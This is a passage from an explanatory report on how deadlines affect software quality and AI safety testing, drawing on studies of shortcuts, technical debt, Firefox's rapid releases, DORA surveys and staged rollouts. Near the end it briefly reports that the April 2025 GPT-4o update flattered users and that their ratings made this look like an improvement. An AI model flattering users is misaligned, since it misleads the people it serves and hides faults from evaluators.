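Managers could also change the penalties. If the penalty for taking a shortcut alone rose from 2 to 2.8 for each developer, the threshold would fall from 50% to 30%. The blog post suggests regular code reviews, which might raise the penalty by exposing whoever took the shortcut. Its author doubts that the model has any practical use, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the values that go into it. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but the observation that people hide problems when they alone would be punished for admitting them doesn't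 depend on the exact numbers.

### Two tests of Austin's model

Basten and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical tests of the model, with students from a software development course at a German university. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut, without writing any software. They played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another, and each penalty reduced their pay. In the second experiment, 124 students worked on small web-page tasks for 11 rounds. The researchers varied only how often deadlines were unrealistic, and the model's threshold was 50% throughout.

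| Experiment | Unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75 | 30 |
| Choices only | 60% | 42 | 25 |
| Choices only | 75% | 44 | 33 |
| Choices only | 90% | 21 | 19 |
| Web-page tasks | 40% | 58 | 26 |
| Web-page tasks | 50% | 45 | 24 |
| Web-page tasks | 70% | 37 | 27 |
| Web-page tasks | 90% | 40 | 36 |

Basten and colleagues focused on the third column of the table. Students who faced an unrealistic deadline were more likely to admit it when such deadlines were common. In the first experiment, they almost always admitted it by the second set of rounds at 90%. The researchers concluded that the model was broadly right but that the real threshold was higher than the theoretical one, and that time pressure could be "software engineering's best friend".

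The last column supports a less encouraging conclusion. Users care how many shortcuts the software contains, not how honestly the developers behaved under impossible deadlines. In the second experiment, the students took more shortcuts per task at 90% than at 40%, because the number of unrealistic deadlines doubled while the share that led to shortcuts fell by less than a third. Even in the first experiment, which is more favourable to Austin, the number of shortcuts was higher at 75% than at 60%, although the model predicts none in that range.

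The statistics are also weaker than they first appear. The main test treated every decision as a separate piece of evidence, although each student made many decisions and responded to the same partner for several rounds. When the researchers compared pairs of students instead, the trend in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant. They also acknowledged that setting unrealistic deadlines nine times out of ten might be unworkable for an organisation. The model, they added, fits teams less well if their members discuss their deadlines.

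### Paying testers to hurry

Austin's developers decide whether to do the work properly, whereas other experiments measure how well people work when they are trying to do it properly but have a reason to hurry. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 54 students at Aalto University in Finland, who provided 97 observations over two sessions. The students read a description of what a program should do, first for a cash machine and then for an online shop. They wrote test cases for the program and recorded any defects they found in the description. One group worked under time pressure in the first session and the other in the second, so most students worked under both conditions.

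The researchers created the pressure with a bonus for speed. They multiplied a student's points by 1.8 if she finished in five minutes, by 1.0 if she took 45 minutes and by 0.2 if she took 85. Every student lost the same fraction of her points for each extra minute, whereas a fixed time limit would have put much more pressure on slow workers than on fast ones.

Efficiency rose by an average of 1.28 standard deviations for test writing, a large effect, and 0.65 for defect detection, a medium one. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness (the total amount of good work done, regardless of time spent) or increase in frustration. They recommended moderate pressure for limited periods on well-structured, straightforward tasks.

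The lack of a significant loss does not show that there was no loss. The quality of the test cases was practically the same in both conditions, but the students under pressure found somewhat fewer defects, and an experiment of this size can miss a small or moderate decline. The pressure was also mild. At most 3.6% of the course total was at stake, and a student who suspected that she had missed something could give up a few points to keep looking, whereas a tester whose model has a fixed launch date cannot choose to take longer.

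In *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013), 130 people tested software by hand. Kuutila and colleagues report that those with restricted time found clearly fewer defects each, though more per hour. Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, because different people notice different things. Someone then has to sort out the duplicate reports. In a later paper with Petersen, Mäntylä acknowledged that the experiment had not given the two groups equal conditions.

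AI developers might find that calculation somewhat encouraging, because a company that can't move its launch date can still hire more testers. OpenAI booked evaluators in several cities for the GPT-4o tests. But extra testers help only with work that many people can do at once. Twenty testers can try different conversations in the same afternoon, but they can't speed up a test in which each step depends on the one before.

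### Can moderate pressure help?

If mild pressure makes people efficient and severe pressure makes them careless, some amount in between should be best. Psychologists have long described such a pattern, the Yerkes–Dodson law, in which performance improves as people become more alert and then declines as they become too agitated. Performance plotted against pressure forms an upside-down U, so the time a project takes forms an upright one.

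In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, Nan and Harter (2009) looked for this shape in company data. Kuutila and colleagues describe the study, which covered 66 projects and defined schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time cut in negotiations with the customer. If a project is estimated to take ten months but the customer is promised it in eight, the pressure is 20%. Nan and Harter adjusted for the size, complexity and quality of each project and for how mature the company's working methods were.

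Budget pressure had the expected U-shaped effect on project duration and effort, but schedule pressure did not. Projects with tighter schedules took less time and somewhat less effort, with no sign of a turning point. One possible reason is that few customers asked for anything extreme, so the data may not include the point at which more pressure hurts. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) had earlier reported a U-shape for schedule pressure too, but Kuutila and colleagues trust that study less because it omitted basic details such as the number of projects.

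Neither study shows that moderate pressure improves quality. The 2003 study found no significant effect on quality. In the appendix to the 2009 paper, Kuutila and colleagues found that projects under more schedule pressure had more defects for their size, while those under more budget pressure had fewer. Both correlations were moderate and not adjusted for confounders. *Time Pressure Improves Productivity & Quality*, a post by the training company Mountain Goat Software, cites Nan and Harter as evidence that cutting a team's estimate by up to 20% speeds up delivery, but their analysis did not test the title's claim about quality.

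A survey by Maruping and colleagues, which Kuutila and colleagues also cover, found that software teams worked together better as deadline pressure rose, but only up to a point, after which they worked together less well. This decline did not appear in teams whose leaders were good at setting interim milestones and reordering priorities. If that is right, a well-run team can withstand more pressure than a badly run one, so there is no single safe amount.

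### Why the studies disagree

Some tasks cannot be done faster under time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment by Topi and colleagues in which people who wrote database queries under a time limit produced fewer correct queries and were no quicker per query, apparently because they had no good way of speeding up. Another study, at a telecoms company, attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty or inefficient algorithms, but only 17% for missing or wrong functions. Haste seems to harm hard thinking more than routine work, though these percentages rest on people's judgement of what caused each defect.

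Experience probably matters, but the evidence is mixed on how. In one experiment, accountants improved under time pressure while students got worse, but in a software maintenance experiment, the less knowledgeable participants gained more speed than the experts. Mäntylä and colleagues cite a study of 179 professional auditors, who became more efficient but less effective, like the hurried software testers. Auditing resembles safety testing more than programming does, because auditors also have to find problems in other people's work. The result suggests that professional training doesn't prevent the loss of effectiveness.

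The studies also measured quality at different times. An experiment ends after an hour or two, before anyone has to maintain the code. In simulation models based on interviews with developers and managers, people under pressure work faster at first but skip reviews, tests and documentation, which causes errors they have to fix later. Most such models therefore assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort, while most measurements show people working more efficiently. Both can be right if people save time early and the extra work comes later. Checking this requires records from real projects over months or years, such as data on code debt before release dates.

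### Safety testing under time pressure

Testing is the last stage before a release, so delays in any earlier stage leave less time for it. Kuutila and colleagues found more studies of time pressure in testing and other quality checks than in any other single phase of development. In one survey they cite, 75% of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software. A company can therefore rush its testers without rushing its programmers, if the programmers finish late and the launch date doesn't change.

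The gain in efficiency that most experiments report is little reassurance for safety tests, because a more efficient test can still miss more faults. Suppose a team finds ten serious faults in ten days, or seven in four days. The shorter test finds 1.75 faults a day instead of one, but the company releases a product with three more serious faults in it. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times in 2025, that automation had made its tests more efficient, leaves open how many faults the faster tests missed.

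Deadlines may also change what testers look for. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023) combined several experiments and found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias among software testers. Testers with this bias tend to check that a program does what it should and neglect cases where it might do something else. This could be a serious problem in testing for dangerous capabilities, where the purpose is to find behaviour nobody intended.

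None of the experiments described here involved testing a language model, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Austin's model is perhaps the most relevant to safety tests, because it concerns shortcuts that nobody else can see. Users soon notice a missing function, but they can't tell from the product that someone dropped or shortened a test, and the results of the remaining tests can look good. If a company lists its planned tests and their lengths before testing begins, and shows the list to someone outside the team, a tester who runs out of time can no longer hide the omission. She has to report it, and the managers then have to decide openly whether to launch without the test or wait for it.

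## Do deadlines leave debt in the code, and does the debt cause failures?

Laboratory experiments are too short to show how haste affects a program that people use and change for years. To study those effects, researchers have measured the code of real projects, counted defects and asked programmers what went wrong. Most have studied either the causes of debt or its effects, but not both.

### Debt in the weeks before a release

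Edbert and colleagues ran their roughly 12,300 daily snapshots of eight open-source projects, all of which release on fixed dates, through SonarQube, a tool that scans source code for known flaws. SonarQube estimates how many minutes each flaw would take to fix, and the sum of these estimates is called the SQALE index. Nobody times the actual repairs, and the index does not count missing tests.

The researchers looked at how fast the index was changing each day, rather than how high it was. They plotted these changes for each interval between two releases and sorted the curves by shape. In a "valley", debt builds up quickly just after one release, slowly in the middle of the interval and quickly again before the next. In a "hill", it builds up fastest partway through the interval. The invented figures below show minutes of debt added in each week of a four-week interval.

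| Week | Valley | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 5 | 70 |
| 4, ending with the release | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 165 | 165 |

Both teams have added the same amount of new debt by the release. The shape of the curve shows when they added it, so a valley is evidence of a late rush but not of a worse product.

The results differed greatly between projects. In the next table, the third column gives the most common shape and the share of intervals that had it. The fourth gives the share of releases followed within a week by a jump in new issues (faults, requests and tasks logged for the project).

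| Project | Releases | Most common shape | Jump in new issues after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | monthly | valley, 56% | 85% |
| GitLab | monthly | valley, 50% | 9% |
| Kubernetes | three a year | hill, 74% | 56% |
| Ansible | two a year | valley, 50% | 0% |
| Django | monthly | hill, 43% | 40% |
| Jenkins | weekly | flat, 43% | 34% |
| Go | two a year | double hill, 28% | 32% |
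| Eclipse | four a year | no recognised shape, 48% | 0% |

Edbert and colleagues concluded that debt built up as deadlines approached in the first four projects but not in the other four. The buildup was clearest in Home Assistant, which controls household devices. Jenkins, which automates building and testing software, most often showed no change in the rate.

The division between the two groups is not sharp. Kubernetes and Django both mostly produced hills, but the researchers put them in different groups because Kubernetes's peaks came shortly before the release and Django's came earlier. They acknowledged having no fixed thresholds for sorting the curves. Debt also built up faster towards the end in about 40% of Django's intervals, counting both valleys and steady increases, compared with 69% of Home Assistant's. Ansible's percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that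 its result rests on only six intervals.

One researcher sorted the curves by eye and another checked the work. They agreed almost perfectly, but a person who checks someone else's labels is more likely to agree with them than one who labels the curves independently. The researchers chose not to run a statistical test because they thought a coefficient would lose some of the meaning in the shapes. As a result, it is unknown how often valleys would appear by chance in a project with no deadlines.

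Edbert and colleagues also did not adjust the index for the size of the program. If a team adds a lot of ordinary code in the week before a deadline, the index rises even if the code is no worse. The adjustment matters because an earlier study of 66 Java projects, which they cite, found that total debt grew over time in most projects but shrank relative to the size of the code. Other figures from Edbert and colleagues count somewhat against the explanation that the index rose because teams added more code. The number of separate changes that programmers submitted jumped in the week before 53% of Home Assistant's deadlines and 63% of GitLab's, but the amount of code they changed jumped before only 16% and 29%.

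Either project age or team size could explain the split. Edbert and colleagues point out that the four projects without a clear build-up are all more than 200 months old, and suggest that mature projects take more care to repay debt. They also point out that the other four have the most contributors, and large teams are harder to coordinate. Since the older projects also have fewer contributors, data from eight projects aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers reported no evidence of causality between deadlines and debt across all the projects.

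A jump in new issues after a release may not mean the work was rushed, because many more people use the new code after a release and would report more faults even if nobody had hurried. For Home Assistant, issues labelled as bug fixes jumped after 69% of deadlines. GitLab's new issues tended to jump before the release instead, as one would expect if its staff found problems while joining the pieces together. Jenkins releases every Tuesday, so the week after one release is the week before the next, and the timing of its new issues means little.

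### What programmers blame

Programmers can often explain why they wrote a piece of code, which a scan of the code can't reveal, so researchers have surveyed them. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) pooled 653 valid responses from software workers in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Serbia and the United States. The survey, part of an international project called InsighTD, ran from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. Each person chose a project, described an example of debt that had seriously affected it, and named the immediate cause and any others.

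Deadlines were the most cited cause of debt, with 170 mentions, which is at most about a quarter of the respondents. Others blamed poor planning, weak project management or a lack of experience. The most cited effect of debt was late delivery, with 142 mentions, which fits Wiese's account of how debt adds to the pressure of the next deadline. Terese Besker's doctoral thesis (2020) gives some idea of how strong that effect could be, reporting that developers estimated they lose 23% of their working time to technical debt.

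These answers are good evidence that deadlines sometimes produce debt, because a developer who pasted the same rule into three files the night before a launch knows whether the launch was the reason. But the answers are poor evidence of how often this happens, because the survey asked only about projects that had debt. Suppose 90 of 100 projects with debt had a tight deadline. That would mean little if 90 of 100 projects without debt had one too.

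People may also prefer to blame a date that someone else set. This can't fully explain the answers, since many people blamed inexperience, but the wording of the question clearly matters. Ramač and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 536 people at three large organisations ranked a list of 14 causes, and poor choices about the software's architecture ranked first. The InsighTD respondents answered in their own words, but only after reading a definition of technical debt that mentioned its short-term benefit, which could have made them think of deadlines. The research teams recruited them through personal contacts, industry groups and social media, so they may not be typical of the industry.

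The survey also found that causes related to planning and management, including deadlines, were linked to test debt more often than expected, while code debt was linked more often to causes such as poor-quality or inherited code. If respondents were right, deadline pressure mainly results in tests that nobody wrote or ran. The SQALE index would miss much of this debt, which limits what Edbert and colleagues could detect. The employees who complained about OpenAI's launches also described shortened tests, not bad code.

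Blaming a deadline also explains fairly little, since somebody chose the date. In *What's behind tight deadlines?*, Rebouças de Almeida, Treude and Kulesza (2023) asked 71 practitioners how business decisions contribute to debt. Seventeen answers mentioned market pressure, such as the wish to release before a competitor, and eight mentioned bad business planning. In one company, the same seasonal promotions had led to "urgent" requests every year for more than a decade. Other respondents complained that sales staff promised dates without asking the engineers, or that managers raised a legal requirement only after its deadline had passed.

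One respondent described pressure from investors. In the respondent's example, a team can spend a week either on a feature that will earn 50 million over a year or on making its regression tests more robust (these check that a change has not broken something that used to work). Choosing the tests would hurt the quarter's results and the share price, so the finance department pushes for the feature. This is a plausible account of how investors' expectations could affect a programmer's work, but it comes from one anonymous person. Such accounts were also to be expected, because respondents were asked for examples of how business may contribute to debt, and two-thirds of those who answered had mainly technical jobs.

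The survey is useful because it separates deadlines a company can't avoid, such as those set by a rival's launch, from deadlines it imposes on itself, such as those set by a yearly promotion or a contract signed without consulting the engineers. Rebouças de Almeida and colleagues think better management could remove some of this pressure, though they caution that their results can't be generalised.

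### Are there more defects in bad code?

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) measured the harm done by code debt in 30,737 source files from 39 commercial programs, using records of six to twelve months of work on them. The tool CodeScene gave each file a "Code Health" score from 1 to 10, based on signs of poor design such as duplicated code. Files in the worst group, labelled "alert", had on average 15 times as many reported defects as healthy files. Tasks in alert files took 124% longer on average than tasks in healthy files, and the longest took about nine times as long as the longest in healthy files.

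Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool and benefits if managers believe that bad code is expensive. The Code Health formula is proprietary, the programs belonged to CodeScene's customers, and the researchers did not disclose how they chose them. None of this makes the figures wrong, and Tornhill and Borg published anonymised data for others to check, but confirmation from researchers with no stake in the product would be valuable.

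The more serious problem is that the 15-fold difference compares files, not equal amounts of code. One design flaw that lowers the score is the "God Class", a part of a program that does far too many jobs, and files with this flaw tend to be long. An alert file with ten times as much code as a healthy one would have about ten times as many defects even if each line were equally reliable. Programmers may also change it more often, which gives them more chances to introduce a fault. Tornhill and Borg checked whether the amount of code added explained how long tasks took and found it explained little, but they did not report the same check for defects.

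The table below puts the figure in proportion. The last column is calculated from the number of files and the average defects per file.

| Code Health | Files | Defects per file | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 12% |

Most defects were in healthy files because there were so many of those files. If a company rewrote all its alert files and they became as reliable as the healthy ones, the number of defects would fall by about 11%. That is a large reduction for rewriting barely 1% of the files, but nearly nine in ten defects would remain. Bad code is worth searching for failures, but it doesn't explain most of them.

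Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that defects might cause bad code, rather than the reverse. A file that has had many defects collects hurried repairs, which can make good code bad. They also mention that programmers who feel short of time may be less attentive and write worse code. Time pressure would then be a confounder, because it could cause both the messy code and the defects without one causing the other.

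*Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), a follow-up by the same research group, used data from 79 commercial projects. Tasks again took less time overall in healthier code, but the relationship was less certain. The slowest work was not in the worst files, so more debt did not always mean slower work.

Other researchers have found no link. Tornhill and Borg cite a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who used SonarQube's rules to identify debt and found no evidence that it affected how long issues took to resolve. They also cite work on debt that programmers admit to in code comments, which found no clear trend in defects. Tornhill and Borg argue that Code Health is a better measure. They may be right, since SonarQube's rules cover many trivial flaws. If so, a rise in SonarQube scores under deadlines is only weak evidence that deadlines lead to defects.

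The best evidence that debt comes before failures is from studies that track systems over time. In *Technical Debt and the Reliability of Enterprise Software Systems*, Ramasubbu and Kemerer (2016) studied a commercial business system over ten years at 48 companies that had modified it themselves, in some cases by taking design shortcuts. They found that technical debt made the systems less reliable. They looked at whole-system failures, which matter more to users than recorded defects, and separated failures caused by a company's own modifications from those caused by errors in the supplier's software.

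The results also suggest that repaying debt can add risk. Repairs to individual modules did more than changes to the overall architecture to prevent failures from a company's own modifications, but they also did more to raise the risk of failures from the supplier's errors. A team that cleans up its code shortly before a release may therefore introduce new faults while fixing old ones.

### How quickly do teams repay debt?

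Debt can slow a team only briefly if the team repays it within days. Edbert and colleagues cite two studies of open-source projects run under the Apache Software Foundation. In 57 Java projects, programmers fixed nearly 20% of the flaws within a month of detection and more than half within a year. Most of the repayment came from fixing a few kinds of flaw. In 44 Python projects, more than half of the debt was gone within two months.

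Much technical debt is temporary, but a substantial part lasts for more than a year. The studies can't show whether programmers fix the most dangerous flaws first. Some flaws may disappear only because somebody deletes the code for another reason. It is also easier to remove a duplicated line than to fix architectural debt, which requires reorganising a program whose parts depend on each other in the wrong way. According to Besker, architectural debt does the most harm to developers' daily work.

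Commercial teams may remove less of their debt than these open-source projects do. Tornhill and Borg cite research in which only 7.2% of organisations tracked their debt methodically. They also cite a study of the video game industry in which developers knew about their debt but rarely fixed it. A team with no list of its shortcuts has to rely on the memory of the people who took them, who may have left. The figures on debt removal also come from studies published before AI tools wrote much of the code at many companies, and those tools may change how fast debt appears and how much work it takes to remove.

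When a programmer takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and repairs the code after release, customers run the weaker version until they get the repaired one. Fixing the code quickly mostly protects later versions, because the next programmer doesn't have to build on bad code. Besker found that deliberate technical debt can suit a start-up, because shipping sooner brings feedback and revenue sooner. That trade-off makes more sense for a photo-sharing app than for a product whose first fault could injure someone.

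### From deadline to failure

No study described here measures the whole path from deadline to debt to failure. Ramač and colleagues came closest in one respect, because they asked each respondent for both the causes and the effects of a single example. They linked test debt to both planning problems and quality faults that users could notice. But they analysed causes and effects separately, and every link relies on the memory of someone who already believed that debt had harmed the project.

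Edbert and colleagues have data on deadlines, code debt and reported issues for the same projects, which comes closer still to showing whether debt causes failures. They did not test whether the releases with the steepest build-up of debt were followed by the most bug reports. Comparing whole projects gives mixed results. Debt built up before deadlines in both Home Assistant and GitLab, but new issues usually jumped after releases in only one of them. Django had no clear build-up, yet issues jumped after 40% of its releases.

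Ramasubbu and Kemerer offer the strongest evidence on failures, but they did not examine the deadlines behind the shortcuts they studied. Combining their result with Edbert and colleagues' does not prove that deadlines cause failures through debt, because the two studies cover different kinds of debt. Edbert and colleagues found that flaws detectable by SonarQube grow before an open-source release, while the debt in Ramasubbu and Kemerer's business systems came from companies modifying a supplier's product. No evidence shows that the first kind has the same effect on reliability as the second.

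Researchers could test the connection using the data that Edbert and colleagues have published. They could compare releases of the same project to see whether a rise in debt late in the release cycle is followed by more confirmed faults, after adjusting for the amount of new code and the number of users. They would also need to compare files with similar levels of debt in rushed and unhurried releases. If the files from rushed releases still had more faults, haste would be causing faults directly, through mistakes and missing tests, and cleaner code alone would not prevent them.

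## Does releasing more often cause more failures?

Rushed releases are hard to compare with unhurried ones because a short gap between releases does not mean that anyone hurried. Suppose a feature will be a week late. If the product comes out once a year, the team has to rush the work or make customers wait another 12 months. If it comes out every six weeks, the feature can wait for the next release, and few customers will mind. Releasing more often can therefore lower release pressure, because a feature that misses one release is delayed for less time.

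Frequent releases also tend to be small, which makes faults easier to trace. An engineer who can rule out half of the remaining changes with each test needs six tests to find the faulty change in a release of 64, but only two in a release of four. Undoing a small release also takes fewer features away from users.

A fast cadence doesn't guarantee either benefit. Home Assistant and GitLab both release monthly, and Edbert and colleagues still found code debt building up before their release dates. Having another release soon doesn't help a team much if its manager has promised a feature for this one. Pressure can also be the reason for a fast cadence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, sped up its releases in 2011 partly because Google's Chrome, which was already releasing rapidly, was taking its users.

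### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Mozilla's switch to faster releases let researchers compare the same product before and after. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) examined 36 public versions of Firefox from 2010 and 2011, 25 from the old schedule and 11 from the new one. The average gap between major versions fell from 52 weeks to six. The researchers used the reports Firefox sends when it crashes and the bugs Mozilla's testers linked to those reports. A version that stays current for longer collects more bug reports, so they divided each version's bugs by the number of days until the next release. Some figures below come from an extended version of the study, *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014).

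| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Crashes per day | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of reported bugs fixed | at least half in almost every version | less than half in every version |

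The first two rows are the main evidence that frequent releases did no harm, but a comparison of 11 versions with 25 could easily miss a moderate increase. Also, 22 of the 25 older versions were minor updates to Firefox 3.6, while five of the 11 newer ones were major versions. If major versions carry more risk, the comparison understates how well the new schedule performed.

The faster repairs are less impressive because the researchers could time only the bugs that Mozilla had fixed, and it fixed a smaller share of its bugs under the new schedule. Suppose ten bugs would take 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days to fix. A team that fixes all ten has a median of 16 days, while an equally fast team that fixes only the five easiest has a median of six. Mozilla's repair times may have fallen for the same reason, since one of its engineers told Khomh and colleagues that harder bugs now got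 pushed to later releases.

A bug fix also doesn't help users until it reaches them. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid releases. Programmers fixed issues faster after the switch, but the fixes took longer to get into a release.

The running time before a crash can get shorter even when the software improves, because the measure covers only sessions that ended in a crash. The drop that Khomh and colleagues read as clear evidence of harm therefore does not by itself show that the software got worse. Suppose five sessions crash after 2, 6, 11, 60 and 300 minutes, for a median of 11. If programmers fix the causes of the two slowest crashes, perhaps by stopping the browser from gradually filling the computer's memory, the median falls to 6 minutes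 although there are fewer crashes. Mozilla ran a project to reduce memory use after Firefox 4, but nobody has shown that it explains the drop in running time, and the number of crashes did not fall significantly.

Mozilla changed much else around the same time. The average number of programmers working on Firefox each month rose from 145 to 227, and the company automated more of its release work. Khomh and colleagues asked six employees to comment on the findings, but only two engineers replied. One thought the drop in running time probably came from changes in Firefox 4, the last major version on the old schedule. The other suspected faults that arose when programmers merged separate lines of work.

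Mozilla insiders mostly defended the new schedule. One of the two engineers said there was "less incentive to cram features which aren't finished into a release", as there should be when missing a release matters less. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a post by someone who worked on Firefox, gives 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for one of the last Firefox 3.6 versions, 1.6 for Firefox 4, 1.4 for Firefox 5 and 1.6 for Firefox 6. Robert Kaiser, another Mozilla insider, warned in a comment that such figures are shaky, partly because they also reflect how much malware is on users' computers.

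Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2015), in *Rapid Releases and Patch Backouts*, studied the switch by examining backouts, in which Mozilla removes a change it has already added to the shared code. They analysed tens of thousands of code changes and bug reports and talked to developers. As with withdrawals, a rise in backouts can be good or bad news. Suppose Mozilla backs out five of every 100 changes, three of them after release, and later backs out eight of every 100, one of them after release. The backout rate has risen by more than half, but users encounter a third as many of the bad changes. In *Patch rejection in Firefox*, Souza and colleagues similarly warned that a high rejection rate may indicate problems in the development process, especially if the rejections come late.

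Firefox released a new version to the public every six weeks, but each version had spent 12 weeks in testing. New work went first to a development channel called Nightly, then spent six weeks in each of two test channels, with successive versions overlapping. Firefox's experience therefore does not show that six weeks is enough time to test a browser. Its schedule also differs from shortening the testing itself, as the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had done.

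*Is it Safe to Uplift this Patch?* (2017) examined urgent changes that Mozilla moved directly into a later release channel, ahead of the regular schedule, because they repaired a critical fault or added a valuable feature. Such changes get less testing and can break things that used to work. A regular release schedule therefore reduces pressure only on work that can wait for the next release.

### What the DORA surveys measure

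DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. It asks how often a team deploys changes (puts them into use), how long a change takes to get from a programmer to users, what share of deployments cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. The first two measure speed, and the other two have traditionally measured stability. Over the years, DORA has found that speed and stability tend to go together, so teams that deploy often also tend to report that a smaller share of their deployments fail.

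A team that deploys more often can have more failures even if a smaller share of its deployments fail. A team that deploys 200 times a year and fails 4% of the time has eight failures, while one that deploys ten times a year and fails 20% of the time has two. If the first team recovers from each failure in an hour and the second takes two days, the first spends eight hours a year recovering and the second spends 96. Which team is safer depends on whether the harm grows with the length of a failure or happens as soon as the failure begins.

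The surveys also count only the failures that people notice and remember. The bigger problem is that good teams may be both faster and more reliable without speed being the cause of their reliability. In the invented example below, 200 teams answer a survey, and half of them have good automatic tests.

| | Deploy daily | Deploy monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 80 teams, 6% of deployments fail | 20 teams, 4% fail |
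| Poor tests | 20 teams, 24% fail | 80 teams, 20% fail |
| Average team | 9.6% fail | 16.8% fail |

The survey would show that teams that deploy daily fail much less often on average. But within each row, daily deployment goes with more failures, so a manager with poor tests who ordered daily releases because of the averages would probably make things worse. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, but they can't easily measure everything that makes a team good.

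DORA's latest annual survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 (Google, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, 2025) and drew nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). Its findings on AI tools complicate the claim that speed and stability go together. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised them as more throughput, often with less stability. In the 2024 edition, greater use of AI was also associated with lower stability, but with slightly lower throughput. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the continued instability was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

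These are still correlations in survey answers, and they don't show that AI-written code is faulty. One possible explanation is that AI speeds teams up without keeping their changes small. LinearB, a company that measures programmers' productivity, compared large code changes made with and without AI and found that those made with AI were 2.6 times bigger, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. A team that releases twice as often but puts twice as much into each release loses the advantage of having few possible causes to check when something breaks.

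Computer logs don't rely on self-report. CircleCI (2026), which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, analysed nearly 28 million runs by more than 22,000 organisations in September 2025. The average number of daily runs had risen 59% in a year, though the median team's had risen only 4%. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the study, only 70.8% of runs on the main version of the code succeeded, the lowest share in five years. This suggests more problems inside these companies but doesn't show that users had more, because a failed test may have stopped a fault before release.

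### How a staged rollout finds faults

A developer can release often and still limit the damage with a staged rollout. How well this works depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 2,000 conversations with a chatbot, independently of the others. The chance that a given conversation goes well is 0.9995, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n conversations is:

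1 − 0.9995ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in 2,000 conversations, the chance that it occurs at least once in 500 test conversations is about 22%, so a small test will probably miss it. In 5,000 conversations, the chance is about 92%. But the developer also has to notice the fault when it occurs. If only one in ten occurrences leads to a complaint or an alert, the developer will see evidence of the fault only about once in 20,000 conversations.

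| Conversations | Expected occurrences | Chance of a record if all are recorded | If one in ten is recorded | If none is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 25 | over 99.9% | 92% | 0% |

The last column would stay at zero even after a billion conversations, because more users can make up for a measure that often misses the fault, but not for having no measure of it. User ratings can even make a fault look like an improvement, as they did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose flattery many users liked.

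Noticing that a fault has become more common also takes more conversations than seeing it once. If the fault occurs in one of every 4,000 conversations on the old version and one of every 2,000 on the new, then 5,000 conversations would produce one or two occurrences on the old version and two or three on the new. Nobody could tell that difference from chance. In 500,000 conversations, the expected numbers would be 125 and 250, and the deterioration would be obvious.

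Now suppose the chatbot handles ten million conversations a day, and the developer needs two days to notice the fault and restore the old version. If everyone has the new version, about 10,000 conversations go wrong in that time. If only 1% of users have it, about 100 do, and the developer still has 200,000 conversations to learn from. The developer of a large service can therefore learn a lot from a small stage, if it waits for the results before widening access. A developer in a hurry may keep the stages but make them too short to learn much from.

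Mozilla's channels worked on the same principle. According to the 2012 study by Khomh and colleagues, a version went to about 100,000 people on Nightly, then to one million and ten million on the two test channels, and finally to over 100 million on public release. Every copy included a program that reported crashes, so Mozilla did not have to rely on complaints to learn of them.

The early users were not typical, though. Many were web developers or wrote Firefox extensions, so a fault that mainly affected office workers with old computers might not have appeared until the public release. *Rapid releases and crashes* mentions comparing each test version with earlier test versions, which had similar users, as a partial remedy. An AI developer that picks its first users at random avoids much of this problem, but a 1% sample will still contain few people from any small group, such as speakers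 of a rare language.

Some harms take longer to appear than a short trial or a single release lasts. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it after two months of daily use, a three-month trial of a few thousand people might detect the effect, but a three-day trial of a million would miss it. A developer that replaces its model every few weeks would miss it too, because no version stays in use long enough for anyone to connect it with the harm.

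### When frequent release is the wrong answer

A staged rollout reveals a fault only after it has affected a user. That is acceptable if the fault crashes a browser, since the user can restart it. But if a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, the first person to discover this may use the explanation to do harm, and withdrawing the model the next day would not erase what that person learned. Even a rare fault of this kind is dangerous, because a determined user can try thousands of times. The developer has to find such faults before release, so the number of releases matters less than whether each one gets the full test.

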